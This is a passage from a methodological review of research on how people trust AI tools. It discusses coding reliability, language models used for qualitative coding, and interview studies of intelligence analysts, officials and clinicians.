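Kappa can be low when a code is rare, even if raw agreement is high. Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, had two analysts apply ten codes to a focus-group transcript and compared their coding with an expert panel's. Agreement averaged 92.7%, but kappa was only 0.34. The panel had applied each code to 7.8% of the segments on average, so someone who never applied any code would have agreed with it 92.2% of the time. The two analysts found only about a third of the places where the panel had applied a code. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting several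 measures together because uneven categories can lower kappa. For a rare but important code, such as *noticed a report the model missed*, the most useful figure is how many of one coder's examples the other coder also found.

The coders must also work independently. Two members of the expert panel had a kappa of 0.93 before settling their differences, but one had been reviewing the other's completed coding. Reviewers who can see an answer are likely to accept it, which is the same problem the agency has with the model's flags.

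Reflexive thematic analysis, the interpretive approach that Braun and Clarke developed, doesn't measure agreement between coders because it treats coding as interpretation, with no single correct code for two people to converge on. High agreement may only show that both coders had the same training. Researchers explain how they reached their interpretation, what assumptions and experience they brought to it, and which evidence counts against it. Hill and colleagues describe their coding rules as aligned with the reflexive approach, but judge the results mainly by agreement with a panel.

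Whether to calculate an agreement statistic such as kappa should depend on what the study claims. If a report compares how often daily users and former users mention a check, readers need to know that two coders would count the checks in a similar way. If it explains why analysts stopped checking, a detailed argument from the transcripts is more useful than a kappa. Dorton and Stanley had two researchers reach agreement through discussion and calculated no statistic. They considered this sufficient because they claimed only that each factor applied to at least one incident, not that it was common.

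### When counts mislead

If 11 of the agency's 14 participants say that they open the original, a briefing note might report that "79% of analysts check the source". But even for a random sample, the exact 95% interval runs from about 49% to 95%, so the result is compatible with about half of all analysts checking the source, or nearly all of them.

The agency can't use even this wide interval, because its 14 participants aren't a random sample. The interval would also be valid only if everyone had answered the same question. In a semi-structured interview, someone who doesn't mention a check may not have had a reason to bring it up. The team could write "11 of the 14 people we interviewed described opening the original" and leave out the percentage.

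Counting excerpts is more misleading than counting participants, because one talkative participant can produce a dozen excerpts. All 18 participants in Wang and colleagues' study mentioned limitations of the tool, and 11 mentioned strengths. But Wang and colleagues coded 66 excerpts about strengths and 44 about limitations, so the excerpt counts make the interviews look mostly positive. The researchers say their counts describe the sample and don't estimate how common a view is more widely.

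### Reporting with COREQ

Readers can't judge any of this unless researchers report what they did. The best-known reporting guide for interviews and focus groups is *Consolidated criteria for reporting qualitative research (COREQ)* (Tong, Sainsbury and Craig, 2007), a 32-item checklist. Items 1 to 8 cover the researchers and their relationship with participants, items 9 to 23 the study design, and items 24 to 32 the analysis and reporting. Researchers have to state, for example, how they derived their themes and whether participants gave feedback on the findings.

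The agency's team should use COREQ even if the study stays classified, because the director needs to know if an interviewer helped build the model. But a team can answer all 32 items honestly and still have done a poor study, because "We did not check the findings with participants" is a complete answer to one of them. *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research*, a review of published studies, notes that qualitative researchers still debate whether the checklist is appropriate. Reflexive researchers have reason to object if reviewers treat items about the number of coders as requirements.

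COREQ predates language models. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* (Fehring, Frings and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for a version that covers them. In the meantime, researchers who use a model should at least report its exact version, the prompts, which stages of the analysis they used it for, and how people checked the results.

### Coding interviews with language models

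The main attraction of coding interviews with language models is speed. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research*, a review, describes a test in which Llama-3, an open model, processed 38 interviews in eight days, compared with four months for people. Its yes-or-no coding was 84% accurate, and 1.3% of the passages in its summaries were invented or miscoded. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) reports on newer models, the best of which agreed with two expert coders 87% to 93% of the time on transcripts from humanitarian work. Agreement rates like these are hard to interpret without knowing how common each code was, as the example of rare codes shows.

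Models have more trouble with implied meaning. Hill and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and a coding tool built on ChatGPT on the same transcript as their human analysts. Overall, the models matched the analysts' average kappa of 0.34, although that is a low standard. They did well on explicit subjects such as consent, but were almost no better than chance at recognising when patients were talking about taking part in design. They also interpreted remarks as being about AI when the connection was weak, which is a particular danger in a study about AI. *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026) also reports that AI tools often struggle with the subtleties of interviews, and that shorter codebooks help.

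These errors can distort a trust study. An analyst who says "Oh, it's always right" may be joking about a model that everyone in the room knows is unreliable, but a coder who takes the remark literally would record high trust. If the same analyst praises the model only after their supervisor walks in, the transcript may contain nothing that a model coding it could use to detect the supervisor's arrival.

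In the same test, Hill and colleagues checked the quotations that the models offered as evidence when creating their own codes. On average, 1.2% of the quotations did not support the code at all, but the error rate was 12.4% when the researchers also counted partial matches and passages spoken by the focus group's facilitators. Although the transcript clearly labelled who was speaking, 8 of the 79 passages that Claude selected were the facilitators' words. In the invented agency, a model that made this mistake could present an interviewer's question, such as "So you stopped checking?", as an analyst's admission.

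Long transcripts may add to the problem. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) cites a study in which accuracy fell as documents grew longer. Splitting an interview into short pieces might help, but an analyst's reply of "same as before" makes no sense without the earlier answer.

People don't always code better than models, though. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five models apply 72 codes to 2,560 messages that educators had sent to an AI platform. An independent expert then compared pairs of codings without knowing who had produced them. The expert preferred the human version in 51.5% of the human-model comparisons with a clear winner, which is statistically indistinguishable from half, even though the human coders had agreed with one another much more than with the models. Such a gap in agreement would normally suggest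 that the models had done badly. For some codes, the human coders agreed with one another but the expert more often sided with a model.

Results varied widely around the average. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders 59% of the time but Claude Haiku 4.5 only 37% of the time. For 15 codes that depended on recognising a teacher's unstated purpose, the expert endorsed human coding two to five times as often as the models'. These results show that a team should test its chosen model on its own codebook, one code at a time, and that agreement between people doesn't prove that their coding is good. Because the study used one expert and written messages, it doesn't show that models can code interviews.

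Some published studies limit the model's role in coding. *Exploring Student and Faculty Insights on Ultrasound Education for Final-Year Medical Students* used GPT-4o only for descriptive labels and instructed it not to infer anything beyond the text. Two researchers compared every code with the transcript and discarded those that the text didn't support. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* gave a model a larger role. Gemini 2.5 Pro coded patients' answers, merged the codes and proposed themes, and researchers reviewed its work at each stage. This carries more risk, because reviewers can reject a bad theme but may not notice one that the model never proposed.

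The invented agency has only 14 sessions to code, so a model would save little time. The transcripts could also go only to a system cleared to handle them. The researchers should do the first coding themselves. They could then use a cleared model to find passages they missed or cases that contradict their themes, checking every suggestion against the recording.

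## What intelligence analysts and national security officials report

Dorton, who co-wrote the critical-incident script, had already used the method to study intelligence work. In *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) asked intelligence professionals about a time when they gained or lost trust in an AI tool. The 29 participants, who had worked for many organisations in the US military and intelligence agencies, described 30 incidents.

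### Why analysts gained or lost trust

Dorton and Harper looked for known trust factors in each account. Explainability and performance were the most prominent, and most incidents involved two or more factors. For example, an analyst might lose trust because a tool gave a wrong answer and nobody could tell why. Improving only the tool's accuracy or only its explanations might not restore that analyst's trust. The researchers recorded which factors were present in each incident, but this doesn't show how much each one mattered.

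In *Trustable AI*, an early article from the same project, Dorton and Harper count the factors mentioned in nine naval accounts, four about gaining trust and five about losing it. Explainability came up in all five accounts of losing trust and three of the four about gaining it, and usefulness came up in three of each. Errors or false alarms came up in three losses but no gains, and endorsement by colleagues in two gains but no losses. Nobody mentioned predictability. One participant said that dealing with ambiguous information was inherent to submarine warfare.

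Explainability appears in only two more accounts than usefulness, and the coding may have inflated its count, because broad categories usually collect more mentions than narrow ones. The researchers treated understandability, explainability and feedback as one factor but divided performance into several, including reliability, usefulness and errors.

Participants' descriptions are more informative than the counts. Several participants wanted to know how a tool worked in general, rather than why it had produced a particular output. One, who collected signals intelligence, understood a system's algorithms well enough to know its strengths and weaknesses. This person used it for tip-offs about things a human could have missed, but didn't rely on it to classify them, which is an example of the functional specificity Lee and See describe. In another account, a ship's captain couldn't tell whether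 it was safe to override a tool's navigation advice.

A third incident took place on an aircraft carrier off Virginia. While the watch supervisor was briefly away, a junior sailor reported a dangerous aircraft to the tactical action officer, who nearly called the crew to battle stations. The officer then realised from the ship's location and other intelligence that the aircraft couldn't be there. The system automatically labelled each contact as the most dangerous thing it couldn't rule out, and the sailor didn't know about this setting. A label such as "worst case, not best guess" could have prevented the mistake, though a list of influential inputs might not have.

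The officer lost trust in the sailor, the supervisor and their whole section, which then needed nearly half the deployment to regain it. An official who relies on an analyst may react the same way and hesitate over the analyst's next warning, even if no model was involved.

However, the carrier's system followed a rule that someone could have explained in a sentence. Its users found it opaque because nobody had told them the rule, which is a different problem from the opacity of a deep neural network. In their MITRE report, Dorton and Stanley acknowledge that they and the users often don't know enough about the technologies in the study to say whether these meet a narrow definition of AI. The incidents are therefore better evidence about unexplained software in general than about deep learning.

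Good test performance didn't guarantee trust either. MITRE (2024) illustrates its list of questions for developers with an incident in which a predictive tool did well when it had enough data. Its users lost trust in it because real operations would never supply that much, and the organisation cancelled the programme.

### How other people affect a user's trust

Researchers usually describe trust in AI as a relationship between one user and one system. Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, went back to the 30 incidents and found 27 interactions in which other people's dealings with a tool had changed the participant's trust in it.

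| When | What affected the user's trust | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Whether users or subject experts had helped develop the tool | 10 |
| Before use | How well other people had labelled, selected or entered its data | 7 |
| During use | Whether people not using the tool confirmed its outputs | 4 |
| During use | Whether colleagues knew enough to notice its errors | 2 |
| During use | Whether technical help was close by | 1 |
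| After use | What colleagues did with its outputs | 2 |
| After use | Whether users could report problems to the developers | 1 |

At least one participant contributed to more than one row, so the total doesn't mean that 27 of the 30 incidents involved a third party.

Some of these interactions are good grounds for trusting or distrusting a model. One participant knew that the analysts who labelled a model's training data had varied in skill and weren't allowed to answer "I don't know". Poor labels can make a model less accurate, so distrust based on them is probably warranted in the sense that Jacovi, Miller and colleagues use. Knowing that experienced users helped design a tool is a weaker reason to trust it. Their help makes the tool more likely to fit the job, but its predictions could still be poor.

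The interactions that followed a tool's use had more to do with the organisation than the model. In one incident, specialists needed a month or longer to work out the correct answer to a question that a tool had already answered. Their answer was a range, which was less satisfying to people who had already settled on the tool's output. The specialists had to tell those people to inform their bosses that they had been wrong. The participant who described the incident lost trust in the tool, although a rule against passing on its output before the specialists had finished might have prevented the problem.

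In both incidents about colleagues' knowledge, participants thought people had come to depend on the AI and no longer learned enough about the subject to notice its mistakes. If they were right, a model becomes more dangerous to use over time even if its performance stays the same, because fewer people can catch its errors.

Dorton expresses the usual view of trust as T ~ *f*(*v*₁, …, *v*ₘ), where T is a user's trust in a system within a given working environment and each *v* is the level of one trust factor. The proposed alternative adds a term for each way in which other people interact with the system:

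T ~ *f*(*v*₁, …, *v*ₘ, *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ)

Since *f* is unspecified, the formula can't predict how much anyone will trust a system. But it implies that two units could trust identical copies of a model differently because their colleagues treat it differently. A team that measures trust before and after a software update should check whether anything else changed, such as who enters the data.

Dorton calls this a "folk theory" and raises two objections. Some of the interactions may concern whether a system suits the work rather than whether people trust it. And when other people enter bad data, the user may just be reacting to a sign of poor performance, which existing accounts of trust already cover.

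### What UK officials wanted before they would act

Dorton and Harper's participants mostly described tools they had worked with themselves, whereas senior officials usually see only the resulting assessment. Hughes, Carter and colleagues studied both groups in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), written for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. GCHQ, a UK intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for government, commissioned the research.

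Between June 2023 and January 2024, Hughes and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise on election security with 16 senior officials from various departments. The officials discussed assessments based on outputs from an imaginary but technically plausible classifier, and the researchers examined what would make them confident enough to act. The researchers warn that the officials may have behaved differently because they knew they were being observed.

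The officials questioned the AI-based intelligence much more closely than they normally question other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with the uncertainty of models they couldn't interpret. They wanted confirmation from interpretable sources, including secret intelligence and public information. A minority asked for technical details, such as how the developers had trained and evaluated the model and how it had performed.

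Officials generally trusted AI more to identify events than to establish their causes. They would use its output to start an investigation or guide the collection of more information, but wouldn't take high-stakes action on it alone. This seems sensible, because other sources can often confirm that an event took place, while its cause may remain in dispute even with a complete record of events. An unnecessary investigation also does less damage than, for example, publicly accusing the wrong country of interfering in an election.

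The people interviewed earlier had expected officials to need less information about the AI. They generally agreed that a finished report would rarely have to say more than that AI was used, because the analyst would already have accounted for its limitations. One said that a report had "gone wrong" if it required any skill or interpretation from its reader. Another feared that details about a tool would lead officials to give it too much weight and discard other sources. The interviewees expected officials to rely on the analyst's judgment of the model, but the officials wanted to examine the model as well.

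Corroboration can make a flag much more likely to be right if the second source is independent. The invented agency's model flags 80 reports a day, of which 16 matter, so a flag is right 20% of the time. Suppose a second source supports 12 of the 16 correct flags and 8 of the 64 wrong ones. Of the 20 supported flags, 12 (60%) are right. But if the second source merely repeats the report that the model read, it might support half of the correct flags and half of the wrong ones. Then only 8 of the 40 supported flags would be right, which is still 20%, even though all 40 would appear to be corroborated.

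Requiring corroboration also has drawbacks. In the first case, four correct flags have no support, and an official who required it would miss them. Hughes and colleagues point out that checking AI outputs manually could take long enough to cancel out the time saved. They also count finding patterns that only a machine can detect in very large amounts of data among AI's main benefits. But the more unusual such a pattern is, the less likely it is that a human source has noticed it too. If agencies always required corroboration, they could use these findings only as leads, which may be the right use for them but is a smaller benefit than agencies might expect.

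The exercise shows what the officials said they would do in one invented situation. Because the outputs were fictitious, it can't show whether the officials were too cautious or not cautious enough. The 16 participants' opinions were also not independent, because those who knew more about the technology led the discussion, which excluded others from parts of it. One official said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Hughes and colleagues expected officials to need less reassurance as AI became more familiar, so the same exercise might produce different answers now.

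### Reducing a model's record to one rating

Officials have little time and vary widely in technical knowledge, so Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying the information about a model in stages:

1. The analyst sees the technical measures, such as error rates, and information about where the model and its training data came from.
2. The analyst reduces these to two dimensions, the model's accuracy and its consistency in the past.
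3. The analyst combines the two into a single rating of "statistical confidence".
4. The rating influences the standard terms for probability and confidence that the official reads in the assessment.

The proposal fits British analysts' current practice of using standard terms to sum up several kinds of uncertainty. It also spares officials from interpreting statistics. But the second stage already removes information that matters to a decision, as the invented agency's model shows.

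| | Reports that matter | Reports that don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 16 | 64 |
| **Not flagged** | 4 | 916 |

The technical measures include precision, the share of flags that are right (here 16/80, or 20%), and recall, the share of important reports that the model flags (here 16/20, or 80%). Accuracy, in the technical sense, is the share of all judgments that are right, here (16 + 916)/1,000, or 93.2%. A second model could catch only 4 of the 20 important reports and still be 93.2% accurate if it raised 52 false alarms. If both models performed the same way every month, they would also be equally consistent and could receive the same rating, even though the second would be far worse for the agency. A model that never flagged anything would be more accurate than either, at 98%.

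The right measure also depends on the official's question. An official deciding whether to act on a flag needs to know that only one flag in five is right, while one who has received no warning needs to know that the model misses one important report in five. Officials can't get either figure from a single rating, which also hides any difference in how well the model handles different types of input, such as shipping records and phone calls.

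The last stage combines doubts about the model with doubts about everything else. An official who reads that a claim is "likely" can't tell whether the analyst's source or model was unreliable, and so doesn't know which needs corroborating. There is a serious precedent for losing this kind of detail. As Hughes and colleagues recount, the Butler Review of 2004 found that several key British judgments before the Iraq war hadn't properly reflected the limitations of the underlying intelligence.

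Hughes and colleagues suggest partly making up for the loss by giving officials technical annexes on request and optional briefings before important decisions. This would suit the minority in the exercise who asked for technical details. It would be less helpful to officials who don't know what to ask, and they are the most likely to take the rating at face value. Whenever a conclusion depends heavily on a model, it would be safer to add one plain sentence to the assessment, such as "In tests, four out of five of these alerts were false alarms."

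### What analysts' work requires

In *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues used cognitive task analysis to study how analysts work. One researcher interviewed seven analysts in UK defence intelligence and excluded one whose role was very different. The other six each described a memorable task from start to finish. A single researcher then coded the interviews and drew a diagram of each task, which the analyst could check.

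Four of the six analysts described keeping a record that linked their conclusions to the original reports and included their judgments and any caveats. Four also described colleagues challenging their ideas. These habits suggest why an unexplained answer from a model would be hard to use, since an analyst can't trace or defend it. But the interviews were about analysis tasks, and the researchers inferred the requirements for AI, so the study doesn't show that these analysts distrust opaque models.

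The researchers' most useful inference is that analysts learn what is normal in their field by reading many routine reports, which helps them notice anything unusual. Hepenstal and colleagues imagine a system that extracts names and places from reports so that nobody has to read them. It would reduce the workload, but might prevent analysts from acquiring the knowledge they need to spot its mistakes. Two of Dorton's participants believed that something similar had already happened to their colleagues. At the invented agency, a new analyst who reads only the 80 flagged reports would have the same problem.

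Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues (2022), in *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis*, evaluated CISpaces, a prototype they had developed with professional analysts. Unlike the opaque models discussed so far, CISpaces makes reasoning visible. Analysts use it to lay out evidence and competing hypotheses as a diagram, and the software works out which hypotheses the arguments support. It also records the source of each piece of information and can gather reports from the public. The researchers asked analysts to rate the tool on a standard technology-acceptance questionnaire and to answer open questions.

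Analysts mostly agreed that CISpaces was useful and relevant to their work. Some liked being able to see the reasoning behind a colleague's hypothesis. All of them considered the record of sources very important. One explained that when several reports describe the same piece of information in different ways, an analyst may mistake it for several pieces. This mistake can make a claim seem corroborated when it isn't.

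Analysts objected mainly to the time the tool would take. One said that writing out every step and building the diagrams would increase the time required "tenfold". Others thought the tool was better suited to longer projects or training. Analysts also worried about compatibility with existing systems, security restrictions on sharing and limited bandwidth.

Toniolo and colleagues conclude that the drawbacks come from the interface and poor integration with other systems, rather than the AI methods. This seems too generous to the methods, which require analysts to set out their reasoning in a form that the software can process. A better interface would speed up this work but not remove it. If explainability adds to their work, analysts may praise it in interviews but skip it when they are busy.

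### A trial with a language model

Dorton and Harper collected their incidents before large language models were in wide use. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues tested a tool based on such a model in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (2025). The tool answers questions with references to its sources, summarises reports, and highlights names, places and dates. The participants were German soldiers aged 20 to 33, many of them master's students in intelligence and security, so the results may not apply to experienced analysts.

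The researchers randomly assigned 14 participants to use the tool and 15 to use the same interface with an ordinary keyword search. Everyone had 30 minutes to analyse a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria, using the same 50 news articles. About a third of the articles were directly useful, and the rest mentioned the attack in passing or not at all. Participants answered questions, citing a source for each answer, then estimated the probability of various claims. The researchers scored the participants' work against that of seven experienced analysts who had no time limit.

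Participants with the tool scored 18.2 points on average, compared with 11.5 for the others. The advantage was clearest on questions with short factual answers. They also scored higher on average on questions that needed longer, more argumentative answers, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Their probability estimates were also closer to those of the experienced analysts.

Yet the tool's users were no more confident than the other group, and the experienced analysts were more confident than either. The researchers suggest that people under time pressure may have suspected that they had missed something. This result is weak evidence about trust in the tool, because participants were asked how confident they were in their own judgments, given the quality of the information. But managers who use analysts' confidence to decide whether a tool is helping could miss a substantial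 improvement, as they would have in this experiment.

Participants who had used the tool thought it could speed up analysis. They rated the summaries highest and saw little use for the highlighted names once they had a summary. Nitzl and colleagues consider time savings likely, partly because the experienced analysts took an average of 3 hours and 49 minutes. Comparing the two groups' times is weak evidence, since the experienced analysts had no time limit and their answers were the standard for correctness, while the participants had to stop after half an hour.

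A half-hour trial also can't show whether analysts would keep using a tool after it had misled them, or how their colleagues would affect their trust in it. *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that researchers often examine trust in AI too narrowly and should use more naturalistic methods. *What's Informing Trust and Adoption?* (2026) questions whether defence's "rationalistic" approaches to adopting AI are appropriate and recommends studies in workplaces that use AI.

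### Which reasons recur

The publications by Dorton and Harper and by Dorton draw on the same set of interviews, so the table treats them as one source of evidence instead of counting how many publications mention each reason. The table leaves out the work by Hepenstal and colleagues because their conclusions about AI are their own inferences.

| Reason for trusting or using a tool | Who reported it |
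|---|---|
| They understand how the tool works or reached its answer | Intelligence professionals interviewed by Dorton and Harper; officials studied by Hughes and colleagues |
| An independent source confirms the output | Intelligence professionals in four of Dorton's interactions; officials studied by Hughes and colleagues |
| They know where the data came from | Intelligence professionals in some of Dorton's interactions; analysts who evaluated CISpaces for Toniolo and colleagues |
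| The tool helps them do their job in the time they have | Intelligence professionals interviewed by Dorton and Harper; analysts who evaluated CISpaces for Toniolo and colleagues; soldiers tested by Nitzl and colleagues |
| A technical expert is available | One participant in Dorton's analysis; officials studied by Hughes and colleagues |

The first reason covers different needs. The signals collector wanted to know when a system was likely to fail, the sailor on the carrier needed to know about one setting, and the officials wanted evidence they could interpret without understanding the model. A single explanation screen for all three might satisfy none of them. The demand for corroboration varies less, and an agency can meet it without explaining how the model works.

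Other reasons came from only one group of participants. User involvement in development accounts for ten of Dorton's 27 interactions, but no other group gave it as a reason for trusting a tool. Limited bandwidth and security restrictions on sharing came up only in the CISpaces evaluation, and only the UK officials distinguished between events and causes.

A reason that appears once may still be common, because researchers asked each group about different things. Dorton and Harper asked about the past, so their participants had no reason to say what they would do with a claim about causes. The invented agency could investigate this by asking officials in its interviews what they would do if the model were the only source indicating that a shipment had left port, and what they would do if it were the only source indicating why.

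## What clinicians and public service staff report

A clinician who doubts a model's warning can usually examine the patient. Intelligence analysts rarely have such a quick way to check, and the officials who read their reports almost never do. Clinicians may therefore need less from an explanation, and recent interviews in intensive care give some support for this.

### When two explanations conflict

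Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026). Eleven had used computerised decision aids, none of which used AI. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and included two cases based on real hospital data. In both, a model had correctly predicted that a patient would deteriorate. The model is designed to warn staff up to eight hours before a patient's condition sets off the hospital's standard alarm.

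For each patient, participants saw two lists, each showing the three factors that had contributed most to the prediction according to a different post hoc explanation method. Such methods can disagree about the same output. For one patient, one list began with the vital sign that had set off the alarm, while the other left it out. For the other patient, both lists included the vital sign but ranked it differently.

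The conflict generally didn't worry participants, as long as the alert was right. They would have gone to the patient with either list. One senior nurse would probably take any warning seriously, even with a poor explanation, because it was up to staff to work out what was wrong. Six participants said in some form that they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

This is a sensible attitude to an alert that only prompts someone to check on a patient. But participants saw only correct predictions, so they never had to use an explanation to spot an error. The study can't show whether conflicting explanations would matter during a false alarm, when a clinician most needs a reason to doubt the model. Such conflicts might also matter more if the model recommended a treatment. One doctor would trust such a tool to list which patients to see first, but not to choose a drug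 or a dose.

Participants also judged explanations by how well they matched clinical thinking. They saw little use in being told that a long hospital stay raises a patient's risk, since everyone on the ward knows that, and preferred to see trends in measurements such as breathing rate. Rahman and colleagues recommend designing explanations to match clinical thinking. However, if the model relied on length of stay, an explanation that showed a breathing trend instead would be more useful to the clinician but less faithful to the model.

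Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter less as users gain experience with a tool. This is plausible, but they interviewed each participant only once, about a tool that no participant had used. A hospital shouldn't plan to remove explanations after six months based on this study.

### What clinicians mean by trust

For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Darla, Miltz and colleagues surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, and interviewed 11. In the survey, 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases their trust, but only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Darla and colleagues interpret the 32-point gap as a sign that clinicians' trust depends on transparency rather than on an assumption that AI is reliable.

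The gap is weaker evidence than it looks. One statement is about what would raise a clinician's trust and the other is about how good AI systems are, so someone could consistently agree with either, both or neither. Not all of the other 53% considered AI unreliable, because the median answer on the five-point scale was neutral. 35 of the 57 respondents had never used AI in clinical practice and were probably judging it by reputation.

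Answers also depended on the patient. Of the 57 clinicians, 43 would trust AI for a stable patient on a ward, 27 for a deteriorating patient, 25 for a critically ill patient, and 25 for an emergency patient whose problem was still unclear. Darla and colleagues suggest that clinicians want more human judgment when the stakes are higher.

Five of the interviewed clinicians also worked through an invented case of septic shock, and their answers differed from the survey results. They were sceptical about AI for routine first steps like giving fluids, and more open to it for harder choices, such as which drug to use to raise blood pressure. The survey was about trust, but these clinicians may have been thinking about usefulness, since few people need help with a step that a protocol already settles. If so, a hospital that introduced AI where clinicians trust it most might win their acceptance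 without improving many decisions. Five people are too few to establish this, but a team could easily ask about trust and usefulness separately.

Interview participants compared pairs of mock alerts that recommended changing intravenous fluid. Ten of the 11 preferred an alert with buttons to accept or reject the change over one that made the change automatically. Eight preferred an alert that didn't mention AI, and some said they were tired of the term. Yet all 57 survey respondents had rated transparency as important or very important. They may want to know the medical reasons for a recommendation more than its source.

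Following the second preference would be a mistake because clinicians can't learn when a model tends to fail if they don't know which recommendations come from it. Darla and colleagues acknowledge that this preference conflicts with transparency, and warn that the paired alerts differed in several ways at once. Some of the researchers are running a trial of the tool the alerts were based on.

### Using agreement to judge accuracy

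Clinicians often decide whether to trust a model by comparing its output with their own opinion. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) observed this at an HIV clinic in South Carolina in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*. They asked 16 staff, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers, to think aloud while using a mock-up of a tool that estimates the risk that treatment will fail to suppress the virus, then interviewed them. The model wasn't running, and participants knew that the risk levels for the three example patients were only illustrations.

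Several participants looked first for the amount of virus in the patient's blood and the CD4 immune cell count, which they already use to assess patients. One participant saw no need to open the explanation unless the tool's risk level differed from their own estimate.

Checking only the cases where the clinician and the model disagree saves time, but nobody examines the mistakes they share. Suppose each classifies the same 100 patients as high or low risk and gets 20 wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 4 patients on average. They agree about those patients, so 4 of the model's 20 errors go unchecked. If the same misleading records lead both to make mistakes, they might be wrong together about 12 patients, and 12 of the model's 20 errors would go unchecked.

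Shared mistakes are especially likely when a model has learned from the people who use it. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that suggests one of four treatments to psychologists at a Danish online clinic. The model's developers trained and tested it on the records of 1,068 patients and treated the psychologists' past choices as the correct answers. If the psychologists tend to overlook a condition, the model will probably learn to overlook it too.

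Five of the clinic's nine screening psychologists tried the model on invented patients while thinking aloud. One trusted it more as its suggestions kept matching their own, but pointed out that they and the model could both be wrong. The researchers gave participants no performance figures, so they had little besides this agreement to judge the model by. In earlier tests, the model had chosen the right treatment 79% of the time, averaged across the four treatments. Knowing this would have given the psychologists a better basis for deciding how much to rely on it.

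This model is also easier to follow than most neural networks because its developers designed it to combine questionnaire answers into scores like those the psychologists already use. One participant said it thought the way a screener does. This is encouraging for the design, but it is not evidence that clinicians would trust an opaque model.

An earlier study suggests that clinicians also judge a tool in daily use by whether it agrees with them. Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight nurses and nine doctors and other prescribers about CONCERN, a system running at two American hospitals that marked each patient's risk of deterioration with a green, yellow or red circle. Users judged its accuracy mainly against their own impressions of the patient, and none asked for an accuracy figure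 until the interviewer raised it. Some did not mind occasional disagreement because they treated the circle as only one piece of information.

### When staff supply the model's data

CONCERN bases its predictions on nurses' records, including how often nurses take vital signs and write notes. Nurses tend to record more when they are worried, so a red circle may partly reflect the nurse's own worry. One nurse suggested using a red circle as evidence that a patient needed more care. A doctor might then mistake the circle for independent confirmation of the nurse's judgment. Intelligence officials face the same problem when a second source only repeats the first.

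Some nurses said they had changed their record-keeping, or would change it, to make the model's circle match their impression of the patient. This could make the model look more accurate to them but make earlier tests less relevant, because the developers had trained it on records that nobody wrote to influence it. Interviews revealed this change, which a test on old records would have missed.

Clinicians also expected to rely on such systems more at night, when they have more patients and know them less well. They said that records fall behind when staff are busy. If both are true, staff may rely on CONCERN most when its information is least up to date. A hospital could check this by comparing delays in record-keeping with how often staff open the system's explanations.

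Schwartz and colleagues warn that participants knew the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team and may have held back criticism, which makes their complaints more credible than their praise. The study also included nobody from intensive care, so its findings aren't directly comparable with the Australian interviews.

### Missing information, next steps and blame

Clinicians often doubted models because they knew what information was missing. Staff at the HIV clinic wanted the tool to include housing, insurance and family support, all of which affect whether patients take their medicine. All five Danish psychologists objected that their model did not use what patients wrote in their own words. Those passages can show a risk of suicide, or that an apparently clear case of depression is unsuitable for the clinic. These are good reasons for distrust, and explaining the existing models better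 wouldn't remove them.

HIV clinicians also wanted help deciding what to do next. One said they could already assess risk from a patient's viral load and needed something to act on. Two described how they would use a breakdown of the risk, and one of them said that if half of it came from a patient's lack of transport, they would deal with transport first.

This would be a misreading. The tool uses LIME, a post hoc method that estimates how much each factor influenced the model's prediction. If lack of transport accounted for half of the predicted risk, providing transport wouldn't necessarily halve the patient's real risk. Patients without transport might also be poorer or sicker in ways that a lift to the clinic wouldn't change. The clinicians liked the breakdown for the wrong reason, so developers who had only asked whether they liked it would have missed this problem.

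Within the same clinic, prescribers talked more about liability and who has authority over decisions, while support staff talked more about workflow and coordinating care. In the Australian study, a junior doctor feared that colleagues would use scores as leverage in disagreements, because people trust printed data more than someone's instinct. The doctor's worry suggests that a model could change who wins an argument even if nobody on the team fully trusts it.

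The Danish psychologists' willingness to let the model decide depended on how much harm an error could do. Some would let it send clear cases straight to an interview if it took suicide risk into account. One was much less willing to let it reject anyone, since a mistake could deny a patient treatment. Wrongly accepting a patient is less serious but can still do harm. Another psychologist explained that a patient might talk openly for an hour and then learn that the clinic couldn't help, for reasons already clear from the written application.

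### What observation adds

Some of the most useful findings came from watching people work. One of the Danish clinic's invented patients was afraid of heights and bridges but had low scores on the questionnaires that psychologists usually rely on. Several participants overlooked an answer reporting a phobia until the model's output or explanation drew their attention to it. "Oh, didn't see that," said one. Researchers would have missed this in an ordinary interview.

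Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) began *Sibyl* by watching child-welfare screeners work without a model. If screeners miss abuse, the child may remain in danger, but an unnecessary investigation can cause a family lasting distress. The researchers worked with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a model to help with screening decisions.

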